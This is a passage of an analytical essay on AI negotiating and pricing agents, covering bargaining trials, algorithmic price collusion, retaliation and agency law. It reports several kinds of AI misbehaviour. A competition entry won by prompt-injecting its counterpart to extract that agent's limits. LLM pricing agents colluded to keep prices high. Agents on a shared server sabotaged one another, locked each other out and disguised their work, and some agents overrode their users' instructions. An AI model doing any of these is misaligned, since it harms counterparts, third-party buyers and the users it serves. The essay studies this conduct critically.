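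A developer choosing a default therefore needs to measure how the model responds to particular kinds of play, rather than an average. In one test, a counterpart cooperates for twenty rounds, defects once and then cooperates again, and the developer records how long the model takes to return to cooperation. A second test pairs the model with an unconditional cooperator to see whether it takes advantage, and a third pairs it with an extortioner for several hundred rounds to see whether it gives in. The developer should repeat each test with the instructions in several layouts, with the payoffs in different units, and with an ordinary purchasing task in place of the payoff table. If the results change between versions of a test, implementing the disposition in a separate program would be safer than relying on the model's own behavior.

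## What tough and cooperative agents earn in bargaining

Several research teams have had language models bargain over goods, jobs and leases, which is closer to a purchasing agent's work than choosing moves from a payoff table. Hard bargaining is different from defection, so these trials mostly test how firmly an agent should press for better terms. They provide little evidence about how it should respond to a broken promise.

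An agent can "win" a negotiation by getting a good price, by reaching a deal where others would have failed, or by leaving the other side willing to trade again. It can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others. Suppose a bakery's purchasing agent never pays more than $805 for a pallet of flour that costs the mill $800 to deliver. The agent gets an excellent price when the mill accepts, but the mill refuses in most weeks and may soon stop selling to the bakery.

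### Telling an agent to be aggressive

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them in December 2025. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

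Some participants wanted a tough agent. One told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another wanted to seem nice, because he would be trading with his coworkers.

The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic adjusted for those asking prices, the remaining difference was not significant.

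This is weak evidence that toughness never gets a better deal. Participants chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggressive agents may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as what they owned. Adjusting for asking price may also remove part of a tough seller's gain, because a high asking price is itself a bargaining tactic. And the market was friendly, with colleagues trading with each other and one participant offering a free day with her dog.

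A second experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), changed the agents' instructions directly. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, told Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for something better. The researchers then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better for their principals, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books that their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would go home with a book.

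Such a concession can raise the total benefit. Suppose two books are left. Ana ranks them first and second, while Ben ranks them third and tenth. If Ana's agent insists on her first choice, Ben gets his tenth. If it takes her second, Ben gets his third, so Ana loses one place and Ben gains seven. This is a good trade for the group, because the organisers wanted everyone to get a book they would enjoy. But Ana's agent has given up her first choice, and in a single swap Ben's agent has no later chance to return the favour.

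Anthropic found that the markets fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about what people wanted, and less because of how they traded. Each participant also ranked ten books, and after a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Winning a book the principal doesn't want gains nothing, so asking a few more questions at the start may help more than bargaining harder.

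### Having the stronger model

In both experiments, the model an agent ran on mattered more than its instructions. Anthropic ran four versions of the Project Deal market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and participants learned which one it was and how the four differed only after answering a survey.

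| | Aggressive instructions | Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that an item sells** | No significant effect | 7 percentage points higher, not significant |
| **Selling price** | No significant effect after adjusting for asking price | $2.68 higher |
| **Price paid as buyer** | No significant effect | $2.45 lower |

The price differences compare sales of the same item, using the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. They are large relative to the median price of $12. A broken folding bike, for example, went for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus sold it to the same buyer. Participants also completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku, which is a big difference because the average person took part in 5.4 deals in the market that counted.

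The models were assigned at random, so these results are firmer than the ones about aggressive instructions. But most of the price advantage is a transfer between buyer and seller. A seller who upgrades to Opus gains $2.68 and a buyer who upgrades gains $2.45. Each has a reason to pay for the stronger model, but if both do, the price rises by only about 23 cents. The extra deals Opus agents made could benefit both sides, unless Haiku agents would otherwise have made those trades.

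Participants with the weaker model did not notice they were doing worse. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents and 4.05 for deals by Opus agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 ranked their Haiku result higher. A split at least that uneven would happen about one time in three if the model made no difference to their preferences.

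This matters for repeated dealing because people retaliate only against treatment they notice. A supplier that sees an insulting offer can refuse it or look for another customer. One that loses a few dollars on each deal because its model is weaker may carry on for years. But a firm that trades every week is more likely to notice than someone selling one old bike, since it can compare what different customers pay for the same flour. It could also rerun a sample of its past negotiations using another model, as Anthropic did, and see whether the prices improve.

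AI negotiating agents could reduce inequality or increase it. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who runs large negotiation experiments with AI agents, says in 凤凰网's report that good models could give skilled representation to people who have never had the time or money for it. If the strongest models go mainly to those with the most resources, they could widen existing gaps.

A Yale analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models examines the same question, which model does best and why, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The university's announcement in December did not name the models or the winner. Readers also need to know how such a ranking measures success, since the model that gets the best prices may not close the most deals.

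### Warm agents and dominant agents

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, measured price and agreement separately. They modelled their competition on Axelrod's tournaments. The 253 entrants, from more than 50 countries, each wrote instructions for a negotiating agent, and every agent ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each agent met every other one, which made about 120,000 negotiations in all. (Vaccaro's total has since passed 180,000, 凤凰网 reports.)

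In one task, the agents negotiated the price of a chair, where any gain for the buyer is a loss for the seller. The other two tasks, a lease and a job offer, covered several issues, so both sides could gain if each gave way on the issues it cared less about. Either agent could walk away without a deal.

Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs, and dominance meant assertiveness and a focus on one's own interest. The same instructions could score high on both.

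Warm agents reached deals significantly more often in both kinds of negotiation, and in the lease and job negotiations they also earned more points overall. But counting only negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than others and dominant agents earned more. Dominant agents also created less value for the two sides together in those deals. Dominance had no significant effect on how often an agent reached a deal.

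Figures for completed deals overstate how much money a warm agent gives up, because they leave out the negotiations that failed. Suppose half of an agent's counterparts are easygoing and half are stubborn. A warm agent gains $100 from each easygoing counterpart and $40 from each stubborn one, for an average of $70. A colder agent gains $110 from each easygoing counterpart but gets no deal with the stubborn ones, so it averages $110 per deal but only $55 per negotiation. A company that checked only the prices in its signed contracts would choose the colder agent, even though the warm one earns more overall.

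Vaccaro and colleagues compare warmth with what Axelrod called being nice, but the two differ. A nice program never defects first, and Axelrod's programs had no tone of voice. An agent's tone doesn't determine whether it honours its quotes or pays its suppliers on time. The competition shows that a friendly manner helps agents to agree. It does not test whether they should keep the agreement afterwards, because each negotiation ended when the agents reached a deal or gave up.

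The experiment also provides little evidence about whether warmth itself caused the results. The researchers did not vary warmth alone, so the warm instructions may have been better written in other respects. GPT-4o mini is also an old model now. A newer one may be less easily swayed by warmth, or may close deals that GPT-4o mini would have lost under any instructions.

### Extracting the other side's secrets

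The agent that claimed the most value in the competition did so by hiding commands in its messages that led the other agent to reveal its bargaining position, a technique called prompt injection. Whenever the other agent then proposed worse terms than it had revealed it could offer, the winning agent asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a question borrowed from the negotiation trainer Chris Voss. The entrant who designed the winning agent worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

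After each negotiation, the agents rated how they felt about it, and the ratings from this agent's counterparts put it in the bottom 4% of all entrants. It did not win because the overall ranking counted those ratings as well as the value claimed.

The entry with the best combined results instead told the model to reason through its goals, its acceptable price range and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating, and to keep those plans from the other agent. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, among the highest rates in the competition. It ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for its counterparts' ratings. So an agent can claim a large share without leaving the other side dissatisfied, if it also increases the total value of the deal.

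The ratings are the closest these trials come to measuring willingness to deal again, but they are an indirect measure. They are a language model's answers to questions about how a negotiation went. They correlate with people's ratings at 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement, in data from 259 people who negotiated with the agents. But nobody had to decide whether to deal with the same agent again. A mill with no other large customer might rate a bakery's agent very badly and still sell to it next week, while a mill with many customers might leave over a small annoyance.

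Prompt injection would probably earn less in repeated dealing than it did in the competition. If the bakery's agent uses it to learn that the mill can go as low as $800, the agent can take nearly all of the $200 gain from each pallet. But this lasts only until someone reads the mill's record of the conversation, after which the mill can fix the weakness and stop trusting the bakery's messages. A buyer that deals with each supplier only once doesn't face this limit.

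### How much a better price is worth

One calculation can combine the three outcomes. Suppose an even-handed purchasing agent pays $900 for flour worth $1,000 to the bakeries and reaches a deal in 95% of weeks. A tougher agent pays $870 but reaches a deal in only 80% of weeks. If a failed negotiation gains the bakeries nothing, the even-handed agent earns them an average of $95 a week and the tougher agent $104, so the tougher agent does better in a short trial.

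Now suppose that each week the mill has a 2% chance of dropping the even-handed agent and a 4% chance of dropping the tough one. On average, the even-handed agent keeps the mill for 50 weeks and earns $4,750, while the tough agent keeps it for 25 weeks and earns $2,600. The tough agent would earn more overall only if its weekly chance of losing the mill were below about 2.2%. A trial of a single negotiation could not detect the difference between 2% and 2.2%.

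The bakery's loss when the mill leaves depends on how easily the bakery can replace the mill. If it can find an equally good one by the next week at a cost of F dollars, the even-handed agent averages 95 − 0.02F dollars a week and the tough agent averages 104 − 0.04F, so the tough agent earns more whenever F is below $450. A cost that low is plausible for replacing a wholesaler of plain flour, but much less so for replacing a mill that has adjusted its grinding to the bakery's recipes.

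These percentages are invented, but the calculation shows which numbers a principal needs. The earlier sections treated the continuation probability as fixed, but in bargaining it depends partly on how the agent behaves, because a counterpart that can leave may do so if it dislikes the terms.

### A year of bargaining with the same suppliers

Some newer tests do last longer. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), language models run a simulated online business for a year and buy repeatedly from the same suppliers. Each supplier has a fixed minimum price that the agent cannot see. That minimum can be no higher than the best price the agent has already won from that supplier, so the agent should open the next negotiation at or below that price. It has to keep its own record of past deals because the simulation does not show them again. It can also use one supplier's price as leverage against another,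 and has to watch for a few fraudulent sellers.

The benchmark gives one score for skill in a single negotiation and another for progress over the year, measured by how fast the price of a repeatedly bought item falls towards the supplier's minimum. The two scores distinguish an agent that bargains well once from one that learns about its suppliers.

But it measures learning and does not test a relationship. Each new negotiation in the simulation keeps only the supplier's type and lowest price, so an agent that has pushed the price down for months faces the same minimum as one that has been generous. A real mill held at its lowest price all year might deliver to better customers first when flour is short, yet the measure would count holding it there as a success. A longer trial therefore isn't enough if the counterpart can't respond to how the agent has treated it.

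### Offers that wear a relationship down

*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models such a response by the counterpart. A seller's agent sets a price based on its estimate of what the goods are worth to the buyer. The buyer's agent makes its own estimate and accepts only prices that leave the buyer a minimum share of that value. If the seller's agent asks for a higher price, the relationship suffers even when the buyer's agent refuses, because the offer shows that the seller was willing to leave the buyer less than that share.

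The model measures the damage by a number r, the relationship distance. It starts at 1, and the seller's profit in each round is divided by it, to represent lost sales and extra effort. After an offer of p to a buyer whose limit is c, the distance becomes

1 + ρ(r − 1) + γ × (the excess of p over c),

up to some maximum. Here ρ is the share of existing damage that remains after one round, and γ is how much damage each unit of excess does. If the offer is within the limit, or the buyer cannot tell who made it, the last term is zero and the relationship mends.

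Xie solves the model numerically for goods worth either 1 or 3 to the buyer. With one set of values from the paper, a seller's agent that has seen signs of high value can charge 1.29, which the buyer always accepts, or 2.36, which the buyer accepts 74% of the time. The higher price brings in 1.74 on average, 35% more than the lower one, so it would look better in a trial that stopped after one round.

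In the other 26% of cases, the offer is 1.06 over the buyer's limit. The buyer knows who made the offer 90% of the time, and when it does, the distance jumps from 1 to 2.6 with γ = 1.5. The seller's profit in the next round is then only 39% of normal. Because ρ = 0.78, profit recovers slowly, to 63% of normal by the fifth round and 85% by the tenth. For a weekly order with a continuation probability of 51/52, one attempt at the higher price gains the seller 0.45 immediately but loses it about 0.93 later on average, even if it charges the lower price from then on. The attempt is profitable only if the continuation probability is below about 0.82, which means the relationship is expected to last fewer than six rounds.

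Xie chose the values of γ and ρ for illustration and did not estimate them from real trade, so the six-round figure can't be applied to an actual market. There is some evidence of the effect among human customers. Xie cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester (2010), in which a company showed some recent customers that an item they had bought was now much cheaper. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months, and the company's most valuable customers reacted most strongly. Nobody has yet shown that buying agents react the same way, and a developer could program them not to.

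In the model, an offer can also be refused when neither side is greedy. Suppose the mill's agent follows a rule of leaving the buyer 10% of the flour's value, and the bakery's agent insists on that 10%. If the mill's agent estimates the value at $1,050, it asks for $945. If the bakery's agent estimates it at $1,000, it will pay at most $900. The deal fails although both agents applied the same idea of fairness, and in the model the offer harms the relationship just as a greedy one would. The mill's agent could avoid this by showing the evidence for its estimate, such as the price of comparable flour. Proving that it followed its rule would not be enough, because the two sides disagree about the value, not the rule.

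### What a longer trial should measure

A trial of these effects would have the same two agents trade for at least fifty rounds, with records of their past dealings. The counterpart would have other customers or suppliers and be free to order less or leave. The researchers would assign instructions and models at random and independently of each other, to separate the effect of a tough manner from that of a stronger model. In some runs, they would conceal which agent made an offer. If overreaching does less harm in those runs, the harm depends on reputation.

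Contracts record only successful offers, so the researchers would also have to log refused ones, along with both agents' estimates and limits. After each offer above the counterpart's limit, they would track how often the next negotiations succeed, how much the counterpart orders, and how many rounds it takes to return to its earlier terms. Those figures would give estimates of γ and ρ, which Xie had to assume. If a counterpart returns to its earlier terms by the next week, a principal can use a tough agent. If it still orders less ten weeks later, the agent should keep its offers well within its estimate of the counterpart's limit.

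The trial should also include broken agreements. No agent in Project Deal had to decide how to respond to a seller that didn't deliver, and the negotiations in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition ended before either side could break its word. If some deliveries arrived late, a few by accident and others deliberately, the researchers could see whether an agent that bargains hard but keeps its promises retains suppliers better than a friendly one that breaks its promises.

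## Harm to people outside the deal

When a bakery's agent and a mill's agent cooperate, both companies gain and nobody else is harmed. But the same disposition can lead the agents of two mills that compete for the same bakeries to collude, which hurts the bakeries even if the mills' strategies do well by every measure used so far.

### Two mills that cooperate on price

Suppose two mills each charge either $900 or $960 for a pallet of flour that costs $800 to deliver. Bakeries buy from the cheaper mill, or half from each if the prices match. They buy 100 pallets a week if either mill charges $900, and 80 if both charge $960. The table shows weekly profits, with mill A's first.

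| | Mill B charges $960 | Mill B charges $900 |
|---|---|---|
| **Mill A charges $960** | $6,400, $6,400 | $0, $10,000 |
| **Mill A charges $900** | $10,000, $0 | $5,000, $5,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging $960. When both mills charge $960 instead of $900, together they earn $2,800 more a week, and the bakeries lose $5,400. Of that loss, $4,800 comes from paying an extra $60 on each of 80 pallets. The other $600 comes from 20 pallets the bakeries no longer buy, which were worth on average about $30 more to them than the $900 price.

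Tit-for-tat can keep the price at $960. A mill that cuts its price gains $3,600 in the first week. Its rival then matches the cut, and the first mill earns $5,000 a week instead of $6,400 for as long as it keeps the lower price. After three weeks at the lower earnings, it has lost more than it gained. By the formula (T − R)/(T − P), the threat of retaliation deters a price cut whenever the continuation probability is at least 0.72. If the rival never retaliated, a mill could earn $10,000 a week by undercutting, and the high price would not last.

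The traits Axelrod praised in tit-for-tat also help a cartel, a group of competitors that keep prices high together. A nice agent never cuts its price first, a provocable one matches any cut, a forgiving one returns to the high price of $960 once its rival does, and a clear one lets its rival predict this behavior.

The bakeries lose more when the agents are generous. If each price has a 1% chance of being wrong, two tit-for-tat agents both charge $960 in a quarter of weeks, and the bakeries lose an average of $1,350 a week. If the agents forgive a quarter of price cuts, they both charge $960 in more than nine weeks out of ten, and the average loss rises to about $5,000 a week.

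Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose (2025), in *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game*, say that this kind of collusion works by the same mechanism as reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma. They study a market in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. By their formulas, two firms that restrict output together each earn only an eighth more than if they competed, but buyers lose three and a half times what the two firms gain. With more firms, collusion is more profitable but harder to sustain. They also simulated a zero-determinant strategy that guarantees its user the average profit of its rivals, as tit-for-tat does in the prisoner's dilemma. The strategy led a single learning rival to collude but failed to do so with two.

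### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The modern evidence begins with an experiment, published by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in 2020, in which two sellers set prices using Q-learning. In this method, a program tries many actions and gradually shifts toward those that have earned the most in similar situations. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that prices still rose above the competitive level and that the programs punished price cuts before returning to the high price.

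Researchers have since disputed what such results mean. Lee cites work showing that prices can also stay high because a program has not tried enough alternatives, without any strategy behind it. But Lee also cites evidence from a real market, a study of German petrol stations. Where two stations had a local market to themselves, margins rose once both used pricing software, but not when only one did. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports that learning programs also kept prices above the competitive level in simulated electricity markets, particularly where the network limited how much power could flow.

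Q-learning is less practical for a business because it needs a long and costly training period before it can set prices well, whereas a language model can start immediately. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano's team had used. In each of 300 rounds, each agent received prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. It could not communicate with its rival and had no information about whether the rival was a program.

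The researchers told every agent to make its user's long-run profit the top priority. In one version of the prompt, they also told it not to do anything that undermined profitability. In the other, they added that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither version mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars. They ran each version 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher with the first version, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and profits were close to a monopolist's.

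The problem persisted in newer models. When Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt in February 2026, the average price was 1.79 for a product that cost 1 to make. Lee gives the competitive price for two sellers in this market as about 1.47 and the monopoly price as about 1.93, so the agents' average price was about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

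Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits made no difference either, though in theory it should have, since threats about the future matter less to an impatient seller. A GPT-4 agent told that sooner was always better charged 1.685 on average, compared with 1.689 under the base prompt.

### Whether anyone enforces the high price

Fish and colleagues found that the agents sometimes wrote about avoiding a price war in their notes. To see whether this affected prices, they went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. It charged more, by about 5% of the monopoly markup. This is better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons may not drive its choices.

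The evidence that the agents themselves punished price cuts is weaker. Under the prompt that led to higher prices, when a rival changed its price by one dollar, a seller moved its own price about 10 cents in the same direction in the next round. Tran and Yu (2026) calculate in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that a seller interested only in its current profit would cut its price by 29 to 44 cents for each dollar its rival cut. Prices that move together are therefore not enough to show punishment.

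To test directly for punishment, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared the rival's response with what it did in the original. Q-learning programs responded with a price cut 1.3 times as large as the forced one, which made undercutting unprofitable. Of nine language-model agents that set prices from a prompt, only one punished the cut. It ran on GPT-5.2 and used Fish and colleagues' set-up. The others that charged high prices mostly did so because of fixed habits, such as favouring certain numbers whatever the currency.

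A bakery pays the same high price for flour whether mills keep it high out of habit or because they fear retaliation for cutting it. The cause matters to anyone trying to bring the price down. Better information about demand might correct a habit, but a mill that fears retaliation has a reason to keep its price high even when it understands the market perfectly.

Tran and Yu also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals. Against copies of itself, it learned to charge roughly the competitive price. Against a tit-for-tat rival, it learned to charge the monopoly price in all three training runs. Two copies of the resulting agent then earned almost full cartel profits when paired with each other, even though neither would have punished a price cut. So a reciprocal pricing agent can teach its rivals to keep prices high, and they can continue to do so even when they no longer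 face punishment for cutting them.

### Different models and private channels

A market with agents from several developers is not much safer. Lee put four sellers in the same kind of market and ran each on a low-cost model with little or no reasoning. When all four ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79% of the extra profit available from acting as a monopoly. The figure was 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for a DeepSeek model. GPT-5 Nano captured none, but its buyers did not benefit, because its prices drifted above the monopoly level. GPT-5 Nano also almost never cooperated in Affonso's games, so a low cooperation rate does not protect third parties.

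Overall, mixed-model markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. Only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, the model that set the highest prices earned less than its partners that priced a few cents below it, GPT-5 Nano aside.

Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing a market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues in which firms run by language models sold several products and came to specialise in different ones without communicating.

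Communication makes collusion quicker and more explicit. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes markets with three to eight Claude agents that paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

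Anthropic does not report how far prices rose or whether an agent that broke the agreement would have faced retaliation. But the agents colluded without long training, and a company that tested its pricing agent alone would never have seen the collusion. In separate experiments with simulated consultancies and software teams, Anthropic found that groups of agents reached solutions that were more effective but less ethical than a single agent's.

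### Buyers who bid less together

Collusion can also hurt sellers. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a network's capacity over ten rounds. Each agent paid its bid and received capacity in proportion to it. When two bidders each value the whole network at 2, the competitive outcome is for both to bid 0.5. Each then gets half the capacity, worth 1, and gains 0.5 after paying.

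If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half the capacity but keeps 0.9. In one run an agent worked out this figure and held its bid at 0.1 to encourage the other to match it. Yao and colleagues describe the result as the best outcome for social welfare, but they count only the bidders. Each bidder gains 0.4 and the network's owner loses 0.8, so the total gain is zero.

The agents learned this partly from the prompt, which explained that everyone would save money by bidding less together. It also told them to signal with a low bid, match low bids, and punish a high one in the next round, which is close to an instruction to play tit-for-tat. Agents told to maximise only their immediate profit settled on the competitive outcome. The experiment shows that a model can collude once a user describes how, even without exchanging messages with the other bidder.

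### What the law covers

Competition law was written for people who make agreements. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Two mills do not violate it if they keep prices high merely by watching and anticipating each other, which lawyers call tacit collusion. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement, but still lets each firm adapt to what its rivals do.

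By these standards, the minimum prices that Claude agents negotiated in private look like an unlawful agreement, if a court attributes the agents' messages to their companies. The penny-for-penny price matching on a public board probably does not. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat an algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it, so a firm cannot defend itself by blaming the software. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, similarly said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

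Two US states have passed laws on pricing software, but neither law clearly covers two mills whose separate agents respond only to each other's public prices. California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, applies to pricing algorithms that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing anyone to adopt its recommended prices. It also makes conspiracy cases easier to bring to court. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 bars landlords from setting rents with software that pools several landlords' data and recommends prices.

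### Where the gain comes from

A delegate therefore needs a stricter rule than the law provides. One possible rule is to reciprocate when the gain comes from exchange between the two principals, and to refuse when it comes from restricting competition or shifting burdens onto other people.

The rule gives the right answers for flour. When a mill reports its stock honestly and the bakery pays on time, both gain because they trade better with each other. Two mills that both hold out for $960 don't trade with each other, and their gain comes at the bakeries' expense.

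A simpler rule against harming outsiders would not work. If the bakery switches to a mill that charges less, its old supplier loses a customer and may have to lay off workers. That harm is real, but it comes from competition, and a delegate that refused to cause it could never accept a better offer. Someone loses in both cases, but the delegate can tell them apart by where the gain comes from.

The rule is harder to apply to an agent that sets prices. A mill's agent can keep its price at $960 with no intent to cooperate, simply because it expects its rival to match a cut. To follow the rule, it would have to set prices from its own costs and the demand for its flour, taking the rival's current price as given. It could still match a rival's cut to keep its customers, since that helps the bakeries. But it could not keep its price high to reward a rival's restraint, signal a price rise for others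 to follow, or start a price war to punish a rival.

In the example, this would cost each mill $1,400 a week that it might lawfully have earned, so a mill has reason to object. But a developer whose agents serve both mills and bakeries has reason to insist on it, because otherwise its users as a group would lose $5,400 for every $2,800 they gained.

Writing the rule into a prompt may not be enough. Lee describes a 2026 experiment in which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues paired language-model sellers and found that outside enforcement reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt did not. A developer could instead limit what the agent can do, for example by removing private channels between sellers, and test how it responds to forced price cuts like Tran and Yu's.

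### Joint purchasing, queues and stock data

Suppose ten small bakeries let their agents order flour together. One lorry can serve all ten, which saves $30 a pallet. The mill takes off another $20 because it doesn't want to lose such a large order. The rule allows both the $30, which is a new gain from organising the trade better, and the $20, which comes from hard bargaining with a mill that can say no.

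It would not allow the same arrangement among nearly all of the mill's customers if they bought less flour to push the price down. That would be the bidders' scheme from the network auction. The rule does not specify how large a group is too large. As a rough guide, the European Commission's guidelines consider joint purchasing unlikely to harm competition when the members together hold no more than 15% of both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. The agents should also keep the bakeries' bread prices out of the discussion, because bakeries that buy together could easily start coordinating their sales.

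Rival agents that share a queue are usually not colluding, even though it looks that way. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents that had no other way to coordinate tried to get jobs into a system with limited capacity by sending it automated requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. If two agents take turns instead, more work gets done and no one outside the deal is harmed.

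The answer changes if the two agents take turns only with each other and leave no places for a third. Their gain then comes partly from delaying the third agent's user. A fair arrangement must be open to newcomers on the same terms, and the agents should count requests by user so that a company cannot get more places by running more agents.

Exchanging stock data is the hardest of the three cases. If one mill runs short, its agent might ask a rival's agent for twenty pallets to fill an order. This is an ordinary sale between two principals, and it keeps a bakery supplied. But if the mills send each other their stock figures every hour, each can see how much the other is selling and quickly detect a secret discount. That makes punishment faster and a high price easier to sustain. Yao and colleagues found a similar effect in larger groups, where bidders came close to the cooperative outcome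 when they could see one another's individual bids, but not when they saw only totals.

The mills' agents can get most of the benefit without a standing exchange. One agent can ask the other only whether its mill can fill a particular order. Or the bakery's agent can ask both mills for their stock, which gives the information to the side that collusion would hurt. If the mills insist on sending the data to each other when sending it to customers would serve the stated purpose just as well, their agents should refuse.

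### Limits on retaliation

Reciprocity can also hurt outsiders when it breaks down. An agent with access to computer systems can do much more to punish a counterpart than stop cooperating, which is the only punishment available in a payoff table. Anthropic asked three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same software on a shared server, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times with each of several models, for up to four hours per run.

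Every model quickly treated the others' obstruction as deliberate, although each was following its own instructions rather than defecting. In retaliation, the agents undid one another's work, stopped one another's programs, locked one another out, and in some cases disguised their own work as another agent's.

Three limits would have contained most of the damage. The first is to keep the penalty proportionate to the offence. If a defection gains the counterpart g and the agent notices it with probability d, a penalty of g/(dδ) is enough to deter it. With the payoffs used for the weekly flour order, that is about 2 points if the agent notices every late payment. Grim trigger imposes an expected loss of about 102 points for the same offence. Better records are preferable to harsher penalties, because an agent that notices only half of late payments must double the penalty to deter them, which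 also doubles the loss to an honest bakery whose payment a bank has delayed.

A penalty should also be reversible, because the agent may be wrong about what happened. A mill can suspend credit for a week and restore it once the bakery produces its bank's notice, but it cannot restore data it has deleted or a reputation it has ruined. In some of Anthropic's runs, its Mythos models first locked the other agents out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. This was possible only because the lockout could be undone. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

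Finally, an agent should not damage anything it shares with others. The server in Anthropic's experiment could have been running a service for thousands of customers. The safest way to avoid such damage is to punish only by withholding cooperation. The mill's agent may demand payment in advance, but it should not interfere with the bakery's account on a payment platform or turn other suppliers against it with false reports. Even withholding can hurt outsiders. If the mill cancels a delivery the night before a holiday, the bakery's customers go without bread because of a dispute they had no part in. The agent should therefore give notice and finish any delivery that others already depend on.

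These limits would not have settled the three agents' dispute, because their users had asked for incompatible things. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the software ran fastest, and the losers accepted the result over their users' instructions. That was better than sabotage, but no user had agreed to the contest. Other agents stopped, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide.

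## Loyalty, honesty and what developers instruct their models to do

A mill whose agent refuses to help keep flour prices high gives up money that it could lawfully have earned. Its owner may fairly ask whose side the agent is on. A bakery could make the same complaint about an agent that overlooks a broken quote or settles for an even split. The complaint rests on an argument with two premises:

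1. A delegate owes its principal the best result it can lawfully get.
2. Toughness gets the best result.

If both are true, a delegate should be tough.

The second premise is a factual claim, and it is often false, because an extortioner does no better than a reciprocator unless its counterpart gives in. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that ruthless agents in Anthropic's book-swapping trial did better by just 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. "Tough" also covers tactics as different as talking the price of flour down to $830, paying late every fourth week and inventing a rival offer, and evidence that one of them works is no evidence that the others do.

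Someone who accepts all this can still insist that the delegate be tough wherever toughness does pay. So the first premise matters more.

### What human agents owe

The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as brokers and estate agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* summarises the American version. An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, follow lawful instructions, stay within its authority, and take reasonable care.

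Loyalty in this sense is mostly about whose interests the agent serves. A human purchasing agent may not take a secret commission from the mill, or work for both sides of the deal without their consent. How hard the agent should press is a separate matter, on which the law requires competent work but not the best result anyone could have got. Under the commentary to the American Bar Association's Model Rules, a lawyer must be diligent but need not press for every advantage a client might gain.

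The first premise therefore sets a stricter standard for software than the law sets for people. A more defensible premise is that a delegate must work honestly, for its principal's benefit, and within its instructions. This limits the delegate in two ways.

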